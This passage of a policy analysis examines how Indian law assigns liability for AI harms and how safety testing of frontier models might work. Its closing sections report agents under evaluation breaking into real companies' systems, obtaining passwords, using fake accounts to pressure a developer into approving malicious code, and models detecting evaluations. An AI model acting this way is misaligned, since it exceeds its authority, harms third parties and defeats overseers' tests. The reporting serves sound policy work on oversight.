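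It is also unclear whether software is a product. The Act's definition covers "any article or goods or substance" that "may be in gaseous, liquid, or solid state" and can be delivered, whether whole or as a component. A robot or a hospital scanner with built-in AI clearly qualifies. An AI model that customers use over the internet fits less well, because they receive its answers but not the model itself. Some evidence supports counting software as a product. The Act's definition of e-commerce mentions "digital products", and the Supreme Court held in a 2004 sales tax case that off-the-shelf software on disks counted as goods. But that case did not concern consumer law or services that run on a supplier's own computers. Downloaded software probably has a better chance of counting as a product than a chatbot subscription.

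Only consumers and those who complain on their behalf, such as consumer associations, heirs or the government, can file complaints under the Act. A consumer is someone who pays for goods or services, or who uses or benefits from them with the buyer's approval. The definition excludes people who buy for resale or for a commercial purpose, except those who use goods to earn a living through self-employment. The exception does not mention services, so a freelance translator who subscribes to an AI translation service may be outside the Act, while one who buys a translation device is covered.

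Bystanders have a similar problem. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot has not bought or used anything. An earlier bill, the *Consumer Protection bill, 2015* (PRS India, 2015), would have covered this case because it allowed any "person or a class of persons" to bring a product liability action. The Act that Parliament passed in 2019 does not have that wording, so the pedestrian would have to sue in negligence.

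Product liability also covers only some kinds of loss. Harm includes injury, illness, death, damage to property other than the product, and the distress that accompanies them, but not "any commercial or economic loss". If an AI investment tool loses a customer's savings, the customer cannot recover the money through product liability. Someone distressed by a chatbot's conversation cannot claim for that distress either, unless the conversation also leads to illness or injury.

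A seller can defeat a claim if someone had misused, altered or modified the product at the time of the harm, but a manufacturer cannot use this defence. A manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn of obvious dangers. It also has a defence to a claim about missing warnings if it supplied the product as a component and warned the buyer, or if the law restricts the product to expert use and it took reasonable steps to warn the experts. The last two defences do not apply to a claim that the design itself was defective.

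### Deficiency in service

The same Act allows another kind of claim, which may suit many AI services better. A consumer can complain that a paid service was deficient, meaning that its quality or manner of performance fell short of what the law required or the provider had promised. Deficiency includes negligence that causes "loss or injury", and deliberately withholding relevant information. The exclusion of economic loss does not apply, because it belongs to a definition used only for product liability. A customer who incurs a penalty because a paid AI tax-filing service made a mistake could therefore claim the penalty. The claim also does not depend on whether software is a product.

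The main gap is free services. The Act excludes any service provided "free of charge", so someone who relies on the free version of a chatbot probably has no claim under it, even if the company earns money from advertising or users' data. A lawyer might argue that personal data is a form of payment, but that argument would be new, and the definition of a consumer depends on consideration "paid or promised".

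A consumer can also complain about how a company advertised its system. Guaranteeing a product's performance without adequate testing is an unfair trade practice, and a company that says it did test has to prove it. Current law rarely puts the burden of proof on the supplier, and doing so would be particularly useful against AI companies because they hold the test data. But the provision refers to products and goods, so a supplier might argue that it does not cover an online service. The Act separately prohibits false claims about the quality of services, but does not reverse the burden of proof for them.

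### Negligence

A person can sue for negligence in the ordinary civil courts without having paid for the AI system or having a contract with the defendant, and whether or not the system counts as a "product". The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, and that this failure caused the loss. Chambers and Partners expect claims against developers for careless design or testing, and against deployers that introduce a tool without adequate checks or supervision. An employer may also be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly at work.

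In AI cases, showing what reasonable care requires is likely to be difficult. A court can ask whether a driver should have stopped at a red light, but it has no equally familiar rule for how many tests a developer should run or how often a deployer should review a model's output. Published standards can help, though most are voluntary. The cause of the harm may also be hard to trace when several companies contributed to a system and none can fully explain a particular output.

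Claimants might try to avoid proving carelessness by arguing for strict or absolute liability, which Indian courts have long imposed on companies that carry out hazardous activities, such as handling toxic gas. Chambers and Partners think similar reasoning could extend to autonomous systems that create inherently dangerous risks. An AI system that controls a chemical plant might qualify, but the plant is already hazardous without the AI. Applying the doctrine to a chatbot or a recruitment tool would be a much larger step.

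### Contracts, disclaimers and indemnities

A business that pays for an AI system can usually sue its supplier for breach of contract. It has to show what the supplier promised, how the system fell short and what loss followed. Suppliers therefore try to limit what they promise. A clause that tells customers to check all output before relying on it makes it harder for them to argue that the supplier guaranteed accuracy. The clause may also help the supplier defend a negligence claim, as evidence that it warned the customer.

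Chambers and Partners describe contracts that divide the risk among developers, vendors and business customers through liability caps and indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. For example, a vendor may agree to pay if a third party sues its customer over the vendor's use of personal data. The contract may also set minimum performance levels or allow the customer to audit the vendor's security. Large customers can negotiate these terms, but small ones often have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

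These clauses bind only the parties to the contract. If a bank's AI supplier limits its liability to one year's fees, the limit affects what the bank can recover from the supplier, but not what an injured customer can recover from the bank. Consumers who accept a supplier's terms directly have some protection, because the National Commission can cancel unfair contract terms, meaning those that significantly change consumers' rights. The Act's examples of unfair terms include excessive deposits and disproportionate penalties. They do not mention disclaimers or liability caps, but the list is not exhaustive.

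Indian law attributes what an AI agent does, such as placing orders or making payments, to the person or organisation that deploys it, according to Chambers and Partners. A company whose agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of ten would probably have to deal with the furniture seller as if an employee had made the mistake. It could then try to recover the cost from the agent's supplier, subject to any cap in their contract.

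### A missed tumour

A medical example shows how these routes fit together. A patient pays a private hospital for a chest scan, which the hospital reads with an Indian start-up's tool built on a foreign company's model. The tool misses a tumour visible on the scan, and doctors find it eight months later. The patient spends 12 lakh rupees on treatment that an earlier diagnosis would have avoided and loses 8 lakh in earnings, a total of 20 lakh rupees (2 million). Khaitan & Co use a similar error in AI diagnosis to illustrate how hard it is to assign liability among the developer, the hospital and the physician.

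The patient has to prove that the delay caused the loss, whoever the defendant is. An independent radiologist would need to confirm that the tumour was visible on the original scan, and a cancer specialist to explain what earlier treatment would have involved. If the patient would have needed the same treatment anyway, most of the claim fails.

The patient's strongest claim is against the hospital. The patient paid the hospital and is its consumer, and the Supreme Court held in 1995, under the previous consumer Act, that paid medical treatment is a service. The patient can therefore claim for both deficiency in service and negligence. The hospital cannot simply blame the software because, as Chambers and Partners explain, healthcare providers remain responsible for qualified medical supervision, and AI output generally counts only as support for a doctor's decision.

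The patient's claim depends largely on whether a radiologist checked the scan. If the hospital relied on the tool alone, the patient can argue that it failed to supervise the diagnosis. If a radiologist checked the scan and agreed with the tool, a court will ask whether an ordinarily competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. The claim could fail if most would have missed it, even if a better AI tool would have found it. The hospital is unlikely to face product liability as a seller, because the Act's definition of a seller excludes professionals whose use of a product is only incidental to their services.

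The patient had no contract with the start-up, which sold the tool to the hospital. To use the consumer commissions, the patient would have to argue that a patient is a beneficiary of the scan-reading service. The start-up would reply that its only customer was the hospital, which the Act does not protect because it bought the tool for a commercial purpose. If the commission accepted the patient as a consumer, it might still have to decide whether the tool is a product.

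The patient would then have to show a defect. One missed tumour does not prove a defect, but a pattern might, such as the tool missing far more tumours on scans from older machines than the start-up had claimed. The start-up may have a defence to a claim about missing warnings if the law restricts the tool to expert use and the start-up properly warned the hospital's doctors. It could also argue that the 20 lakh rupees are excluded economic loss. The patient would have a strong argument that the Act covers the money as "other loss" resulting from personal injury or illness, but that part of the definition is hard to reconcile with the exclusion.

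Negligence may be the better claim against the start-up, because it does not require the patient to be a consumer. The patient could argue that the start-up should have tested the tool on the types of scanner Indian hospitals use. The start-up cannot avoid responsibility just because another company supplied the underlying model. Under the product liability provisions, a company is a manufacturer if it assembles parts made by others or sells a product under its own mark.

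The patient's claim against the foreign developer is the hardest to win. The patient would have to trace the error to the original model and rule out the start-up's changes, the hospital's settings and the quality of the scan. If the model counts as a component and the developer gave the start-up the necessary warnings, the developer also has a defence to claims about missing warnings. The claim would be particularly difficult if the model were general-purpose and its terms prohibited unsupervised diagnosis.

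An Indian court might nevertheless agree to hear the case. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court held that it could hear the news agency ANI's copyright claim against OpenAI, although the company's servers are in the United States, because ChatGPT is accessible in India and the alleged harm occurred there, according to Mint's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI's reply on ANI plea*. ANI has appealed against the court's refusal to grant interim relief. The patient was also harmed in India, but a court could treat the link to the foreign company as weaker because the patient dealt only with the hospital and never used the company's service directly.

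Winning in India would not guarantee payment. If the developer had no assets in the country, the patient would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The Consumer Protection Act partly addresses this by making a seller liable when an order cannot be enforced against the manufacturer. That would matter if the hospital had bought a finished foreign tool through an Indian distributor, but it adds little here because the start-up is already the tool's manufacturer.

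The patient also starts with very little evidence. The hospital has the scan and perhaps a record of who reviewed it, the start-up has its test results, and the foreign developer knows how it changed the model. If the developer has since replaced the model, running the scan again may not reproduce the original answer. The patient's lawyer should therefore immediately ask all three to preserve the scan, the output and the software version. Under section 66 of the Act, the State and National Commissions can bring in outside experts when a case involves the wider interests of consumers. The section does not mention District Commissions, where a claim over an ordinary scan would normally begin.

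The patient would probably sue the hospital first, and the hospital would then try to recover the money under its contract with the start-up. If that contract capped the start-up's liability at 5 lakh rupees, the hospital would bear the other 15 lakh, even if the tool was the main cause of the harm. To recover its own share, the start-up would have to rely on its contract with the foreign developer, which may exclude medical uses.

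## How a new framework could divide liability

MeitY has not published a liability proposal. The closest is a short passage in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, where the drafting committee favoured "graded" liability, meaning that a company's responsibility would depend on what it does, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. The committee also wanted the IT Act amended to set out the roles of developers, deployers and users and explain how liability applies to each.

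It is unclear whether graded liability would include compensation. The committee's examples of proportionate obligations are transparency reports, audits and complaint procedures, none of which compensates an injured person. It also noted a Reserve Bank committee's call for a "tolerant" attitude to "first time/one-off aberrations" in finance. A regulator might reasonably choose not to fine a bank for its first AI error, but a customer who lost money would still want compensation.

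In July 2026 unnamed officials told Business Standard that the AIGEG and TPEC were discussing the liability of companies that develop frontier models, and whether safe harbour should cover them. One official said the argument that such companies just provide a tool, and so are not responsible for what it generates, was "not a fair one". The official added that these companies were generally understood to be intermediaries today. The committee had doubted that safe harbour protects many systems that generate content, and no court has decided whether it does. If the committee is right, a new law denying these companies safe harbour would mostly confirm that they never had it.

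In October, officials told NDTV that the framework could divide responsibility among model developers, companies that deploy the technology, platforms that provide access, and organisations that use the output. That list does not establish whether victims must prove carelessness, whether they can recover purely financial losses, or what happens if one company cannot pay. The consultation paper may not answer these questions either. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* reported in November that the paper would probably ask the public how to determine responsibility for harm.

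### Fault or strict liability

Under fault liability, a victim has to show that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability for products, the victim has to show only that the product was defective and caused the harm.

The main argument for strict liability is that the company decides how much to test a system and when to release it, and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers, which a single patient cannot do. Fault rules also work badly when nobody could have predicted what a system would do. Chambers and Partners warn of a "responsibility gap" for AI agents, because negligence requires foreseeable harm and an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

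The main argument against strict liability is that careful companies would pay for errors they could not reasonably have prevented. Developers of general-purpose models would be particularly exposed, since they do not choose how customers use their models. A column in Mint, *Agentic AI can run amok*, calls it "patently unfair" to hold these developers liable for everything an agent does.

What strict liability offers patients depends largely on the definition of a defect. If a scanning tool misses 2% of tumours, as its maker disclosed, and radiologists miss 5%, a court may well find that the tool is not defective. A patient whose tumour it missed would then get no compensation under strict liability.

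Parliament could apply strict liability to high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and fault liability to the rest. But the committee's third criterion, how much care a company took, is hard to combine with strict liability. If taking care reduced what a company owed its victims, the company and the victims would again be arguing about fault.

### Who has to prove it

In the example of the missed tumour, the hospital, the start-up and the foreign developer hold nearly all the evidence. A law could order them to disclose it, or it could create a presumption, meaning the court assumes a fact unless the defendant disproves it.

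Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a presumption that the system caused the harm, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. These tools can stop a company from winning a case by withholding its test results. But they may also lead a careful company to lose or settle a weak claim because it cannot explain why a large model produced a particular answer. Courts can limit this risk by requiring the victim to present a plausible case first.

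Disclosure only helps if the records still exist. In its new audit guidelines, CERT-In tells organisations to keep security logs for at least 180 days, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*. The patient's doctors found the tumour after eight months, by which time the hospital could have deleted its logs. A presumption would still help the patient, but the hospital might have no records left to disprove it. A consumer normally has two years to file a claim, so a liability law would need a longer retention period.

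### When one company cannot pay

Suppose, for illustration, that a court finds the start-up 50% responsible for the patient's loss of 20 lakh rupees, the hospital 30% and the foreign developer 20%. Their shares would be 10 lakh, 6 lakh and 4 lakh rupees respectively.

Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes the patient only its own share. Under joint liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then claim the others' shares. If all three can pay, the final result is the same. It changes if the start-up is insolvent (amounts in lakh rupees):

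| Who can pay | Rule | Start-up | Hospital | Developer | Patient's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Either | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital and developer | Proportionate | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Hospital and developer | Joint: hospital pays the patient and recovers only the developer's own share | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital and developer | Joint: they split the start-up's share 3:2 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
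| Hospital only | Proportionate | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Hospital only | Joint | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If the start-up is insolvent, the patient recovers 10 lakh under proportionate liability and bears the other 10 lakh of the loss. Under joint liability, the patient recovers all 20 lakh, and the hospital, the developer or both cover the 10 lakh that the start-up can't pay. If the foreign developer has no assets that the patient or the hospital can reach, the hospital pays the full 20 lakh, although it was only 30% responsible.

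Joint liability is easier to justify for the hospital than for the developer. The hospital chose the start-up and could have checked its finances or insisted on insurance, while the patient probably did not know the start-up existed. The best objection is that hospitals required to cover an insolvent start-up's share would have good reason to buy only from large companies, which would hurt the Indian start-ups the government wants to support.

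Parliament could compromise by applying joint liability only to parties whose share of responsibility is above a threshold. If the threshold were 25%, the hospital would be jointly liable and the developer would still owe only 4 lakh. The committee's phrase, responsibility "proportional to the function performed", could mean a limit on what the patient collects, or only a rule for how the companies divide the payment among themselves afterwards.

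### Insurance, safe harbour and criminal penalties

Compulsory insurance would solve much of the insolvency problem under either rule. If the start-up had cover for its 10 lakh, the patient could recover the full 20 lakh. Italy's decree lets victims claim directly from a liability insurer. India already requires insurance for motor vehicles and, under the Public Liability Insurance Act, 1991, for businesses that handle hazardous substances. But insurers have few past AI claims from which to calculate premiums. If they charged too much or refused cover, small companies would have to leave the market.

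Parliament could also change the conditions for safe harbour. It could deny protection for anything a company's own model generates, or grant it to companies that test their systems, label output and respond quickly to complaints. Clear conditions would encourage precautions and let small companies know what they must do to be protected. But if a company met them and its system still harmed someone, such as the doctor whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud, the company would owe that person nothing, and a label marking the answer as AI-generated would do little to help.

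The committee also suggested "reasonable legal immunities" for companies that test systems in sandboxes and publish what they find. Immunity from a regulator's fine would be a fair exchange for that information, but immunity from claims by people outside the test would be much harder to defend.

Some lawyers want criminal penalties too. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, argues in NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* that specific offences would act as deterrents. A wealthy company can treat compensation as a business cost, whereas a prison sentence would punish its managers personally. But managers who fear prosecution may hide accidents. The committee wanted companies to report AI incidents to a national database without fear of penalties, and broad criminal liability would undermine that.

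Italy's new offence is fairly narrow. It applies when someone endangers life or safety by omitting mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system, or by unlawfully altering such a system. India would have to make such safeguards mandatory before it could adopt a similar offence.

### What the European Union adopted and what it withdrew

The European Union has revised its product liability rules to cover software, but it withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

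The revised rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date so that products first sold on 9 December are covered. The correction was published in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and some have been slow to do so. Ireland had still not published draft legislation on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

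The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including cloud services, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. The victim does not have to be the buyer. If a newly released tool had missed the tumour in the EU, the patient could sue the start-up without having to argue that software is a product or that a patient is a consumer. The claim could include earnings lost because of the injury. Once the patient had made a plausible case, the court could order the start-up to disclose its test results, and would presume a defect if the start-up refused. The start-up could not limit the patient's claim by contract.

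If a defect in the foreign model made the tool defective, the model's developer would be jointly liable with the start-up. The developer could not deduct the hospital's 30% from what it owed the patient. The hospital would not become a manufacturer just by using the tool, so the patient would have to sue it under other national law.

Manufacturers still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data not used for work. Someone who only loses money because of a bad AI recommendation cannot claim.

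The withdrawn proposal, which the European Commission published in September 2022, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have created a presumption of causality and let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025, the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

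European politicians are now arguing about whether to bring it back. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act mainly regulates how companies build, sell and use AI systems, and it does not give injured people a right to compensation.

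India could copy much of the Product Liability Directive by amending the Consumer Protection Act. MeitY would need the cooperation of the consumer affairs ministry, which is responsible for that Act and has no seat on the AIGEG.

### Payments a customer did not want

AI agents make these questions more pressing because they can spend money. In law, an agent is normally a person who acts on someone else's behalf, and the Indian Contract Act, 1872 also defines an agent as a person. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reports the argument of Deborah DeMott, an American authority on agency law, that an AI agent is a tool that its developer creates and its user deploys, not the legal agent of either. Her view fits the existing Indian position that whoever deploys an AI agent answers for its purchases. That position protects the seller but does not decide whether the customer or the agent's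 provider bears the loss.

India may soon need a rule on liability for AI agents. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the UPI instant payment network, has prepared a system that would let agents make small payments from money customers set aside in advance, without asking them each time. Banks currently cap such amounts at about $105 for up to 90 days, though the limit could change for agents (Apetrei, *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, 2026). The system was on hold in September while NPCI worked on safeguards and on liability for agents that go wrong (Business Standard, *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards*, 2026).

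Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to keep the kitchen stocked for up to ₹3,000 a week. One week the agent orders the same groceries twice and spends ₹4,000. The next week it buys a blender for ₹2,800.

The double order breaks the spending limit, and few dispute this. Sakhuja, in *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, argues that a customer should not pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, said much the same, according to Lukka (2026) in *BFSI Summit*. He thought the regulated company responsible for the agent could bear the loss.

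The blender case is harder because the customer gave a vague instruction and the agent stayed within the limit. Sakhuja would hold the provider that designed or deployed the agent responsible when it is unclear what the customer authorised. Amazon Pay might have to cover some of these losses under this rule. Kamdar said responsibility could rest with a customer who did not specify suitable safeguards.

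Sakhuja's approach makes more sense for small purchases. The provider designs the screen on which customers give instructions, so it can ask them to choose categories of goods, while few customers would think to exclude blenders. But people who regret a purchase could claim that they never authorised it. Sakhuja would therefore require a record of what the customer asked for, how the agent understood it and why it paid.

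The EU's directive would not help the customer, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as an unwanted payment. The bank JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by their AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### A small business and its supplier

The provider of an agent may be a small company that licenses the underlying system from a much larger one. Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the advisory organisation Future Shift Labs, told NDTV that many Indian firms deploying agents have only four or five people. NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* (2026) reports his proposal that developers and small businesses share responsibility when the business uses a licensed model. The business should not carry the whole risk if the developer controls the system.

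A five-person travel agency might use a licensed AI booking agent that books non-refundable tickets for the wrong dates the day after its developer updates the model. The agency could not inspect or refuse the update, so leaving it with the full loss seems unfair. That judgment would change if the agency had switched off a step that asked customers to confirm their dates.

The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body with a seat on the TPEC, also focuses on control. Its October 2026 guide says that a company that hosts and controls its own system would probably become the main party responsible for it (Das, 2026, *Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide*). The guide calls it "legally flawed" to treat liability as an either/or choice between the organisation using an agent and its suppliers. It is a discussion paper and does not propose new standards.

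Others would place liability first on the deployer. The Mint column supports this because the deployer puts the agent to work, but it warns that agents can create further agents, so the authorities would need records of who deployed each one. Singapore's voluntary framework also places primary accountability on the organisation that deploys an agent, according to Mondaq's *Singapore Slings Agentic AI With A Model Governance Framework*. In India, the telecom regulator's draft guidelines of 30 October would make phone companies directly accountable for AI they buy from vendors.

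These positions are compatible if the law treats the customer's claim separately from the dispute between the companies. The customer could recover the ticket money from the travel agency, which took the booking. The agency could then recover it from the developer, to the extent that the developer's update caused the error.

That would protect the agency only if the developer could not remove the right in its standard contract. The EU directive stops companies from limiting an injured person's claim, but mostly leaves them free to divide the cost among themselves by contract. Its one special rule for small firms lets a manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small supplier of defective software. That rule would not help the travel agency, which is a small customer of a large supplier. If a new rule did protect the agency, developers might charge small businesses more or refuse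 to serve them.

### Agents that enter other companies' systems

Some victims have no relationship with any of the companies involved. CERT-In has disclosed cases in which agents under evaluation gained unauthorised access to Indian systems. The Indian Express reported that one agent reached sensitive information at an IT services company in Noida, near Delhi, while doing research with material from an American company, a former client of the Noida firm. In another case, agents obtained passwords that an Indian company had stored in plain text.

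Mint's *Who pays when an AI agent goes rogue?* found that Indian law offers little clarity on liability for such intrusions. A developer testing its own agent is also the deployer, so there may be no other company to share responsibility. The main question is whether the victim must prove that the developer was careless. The case for strict liability, which requires no such proof, is unusually strong here because the victim did not agree to the test and gained nothing from it. A court could still reduce the award if the victim left its passwords unprotected.

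The EU directive would not cover the Noida company because it is not a natural person. The developer of an unreleased model could also argue that it had not yet placed a product on the market. This is why harm during testing has become part of the European debate, as Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Even OpenAI, a likely defendant, has shown some support for new rules. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

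## Safety testing for AI systems

India has no general requirement to test AI systems before release. Such a requirement would be meant to find dangerous faults before a system harms someone, whereas liability rules apply afterward. Unnamed officials have described several possible requirements since June 2026, but MeitY has not formally proposed any.

### The options officials have described

Testing standards could apply to every kind of AI system, while most of the other options concern frontier models. All the options are still under discussion.

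| Option | Where officials described it | Systems it might cover | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards for safety and reliability | NDTV, November | AI systems in general | Whether companies would have to follow them |
| Vetting before release, perhaps through a sandbox trial | NDTV, October | Particularly capable models | Who would do the vetting, and whether a fail would block release |
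| Limits on certain functions or users | NDTV, October | Models that carry particular risks | Which functions, users and models |
| Parameters for serving Indian users | Business Standard, June | Frontier models | What the parameters would be |
| Emergency orders to stop a tool or service | Business Standard, June | Any AI tool or service | Grounds, time limits and appeals |

Officials have used the word "sandbox" for two things. In October they meant a trial of a very capable model before wider release. In June one official described a sandbox in which companies would develop and operate AI products. The June version would continue after launch and would give the government far more control over ordinary services.

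Limiting a model's functions or users could be an alternative to refusing its release. For example, a developer might offer a model's full hacking abilities only to approved security companies. Making any of these options compulsory would probably require a new statutory power.

### The techno-legal white paper

The government has published more about its general method than about these options. On 23 January 2026, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser released a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, which has no legal force. According to the Independent Directors Databank (2026), a portal for company directors, the office argued that "command-and-control" laws alone are not enough because AI systems adapt, spread and cross borders too easily.

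Like the Governance Guidelines, the white paper takes a techno-legal approach, in which the software itself prevents or records breaches. MeitY's framework for sharing AI training data is an example. Suppose a start-up wants to train a model on a hospital's scans. The hospital removes the patients' identities and encrypts the files. The start-up states its purpose, and contract software checks the request against the hospital's policy. If the request passes, the start-up trains its model in a secure environment that never exposes the raw data. Lexplosion Solutions' *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (2026) describes these steps.

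The approach works well for rules that software can easily check, such as a requirement that requests match an approved purpose. Software cannot decide whether a tool that reads medical scans is safe enough for patients, because someone first has to choose an acceptable error rate.

The white paper divides an AI system's life into five stages: data collection, protection of data in use, training and model assessment, safe operation, and trusted agents (Werner's *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design* (2026)). According to the law firm AMLEGALS, systems that could affect life, liberty, health or access to justice would face assessment before use, stress tests, later audits and incident reporting. Stock-control software would have lighter duties. The government would offer incentives for other, voluntary measures, including transparency reports and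 red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave (New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026)). Compulsory vetting of frontier models would go further than these proposals.

Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026) lists two difficulties that are particularly relevant to testing. Developers abroad may not have built in Indian safeguards, and the people an AI system assesses, such as patients, often do not use it themselves and have little chance to contest the result. Complaints will therefore miss many errors, which is a good reason to test such systems before a hospital or public agency adopts them.

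### How a testing rule would work

The government would first have to decide which systems the rule covers. The white paper classifies a system by its use, whereas the options for frontier models depend on how powerful the model is. Either criterion alone would miss some risky systems. The tool that missed a tumour in the earlier example is high-risk because of its use, but it is not a frontier model. Even if most people use a frontier model to draft emails, it could also help someone break into a power company's computers.

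The testing authority would then have to name the harms and choose a test for each. It could measure how many tumours the scan-reading tool misses on scans from Indian hospitals, including those with older machines. For frontier models, NDTV lists concerns including finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, giving instructions for harmful activity, and unauthorised actions by agents. Testers would need to find out whether a model can do each of these, whether a determined user can get past its safeguards, and whether it ever exceeds its authority without being prompted.

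The developer, a private auditor or a government body could run the tests. Developers know their models best, but they also want to pass. A government tester is more independent, but needs skilled staff and access that the developer may be reluctant to give. The UK government says its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading systems before and after deployment and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. India's institute does not seem ready for this. On 3 December Anthropic looked forward to working with it "once it is operational", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to set up applied frontier AI lab in India*.

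A developer whose model failed a safety test could fix and retest it, release it with some functions switched off, or hold it back. The tester would need a deadline, because leaving an application undecided has the same effect as refusing it. Passing the test would not determine who pays if the system later caused harm.

Updates complicate this further. The travel agency in the previous section lost money because a developer changed its booking agent overnight, and a test at launch would not have caught the error. Repeating a full evaluation after every small change would be impractical, so a rule could require a short, fixed set of tests after each update and a full evaluation only when the developer adds something substantial, such as the ability to make payments. Fixed tests are good at detecting when a model has got worse, but OpenAI says a model may work out how the testers are grading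 it (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

### Which models count as frontier models

Officials told NDTV that the law could define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, but that its capabilities might also need to be assessed. The ministry has studied other countries' approaches, one official said in Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*. The EU requires extra evaluation of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to an encyclopedia article on its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

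A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by its training tokens (pieces of words), and then by six. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the model afterwards takes about four more. EKA-1, a model that the Bengaluru company Socket AI built with government support, has 26 billion parameters and trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Financial Express. Its training compute was therefore about:

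6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This estimate is less than an eighth of the EU's threshold and about 1% of California's. It assumes that every parameter is active for every token, so the true figure is lower if EKA-1 is one of the models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Socket AI would have needed a model of about 222 billion parameters to reach the EU's threshold with the same data.

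Other models that the government subsidises are unlikely to come much closer. Financial Express reports that the IndiaAI Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU hours and supported 237 projects by the end of July. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for a recent data-centre GPU, those hours would total about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, barely enough to train one model above the EU's line. At either threshold, a rule based on compute would for now mostly cover large foreign developers.

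Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. A company could take an existing model of EKA-1's size and train it further on a billion tokens of hacking exercises. This would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a sixty-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and could produce a much more dangerous model. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. Conversely, an inefficient developer could exceed the threshold with a fairly harmless model.

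A capability test avoids these errors but is circular, because testers must evaluate a model to learn whether it needs evaluating. The government could use compute to decide which models need a short screening test, and reserve the full evaluation for those that show dangerous abilities. It would also need to screen smaller models trained for risky tasks such as hacking.

### What the 2026 incidents mean for testing

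Several of the year's worst incidents with AI agents happened during safety or capability tests. In a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate UK AISI test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts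 to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

If India required sandbox trials, it would therefore also need rules for the sandbox. Testers should at least isolate it from the internet, watch the agents while they work, and report any escape. OpenAI and the UK AISI made mistakes despite their expertise, so a new Indian tester could easily make similar ones.

The incidents also suggest that release is a late point at which to intervene. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and some models may never reach the market, according to Inc. Russia's account of a UK AISI letter to Britain's prime minister. An Indian vetting process that began with an application to release a model would miss this internal use. MeitY would also find it hard to oversee tests in a foreign company's laboratory, even though agents under evaluation have already entered Indian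 companies' systems. India would probably depend on the developer's own government to oversee them, or on prompt reports from the company.

### What would count as a pass

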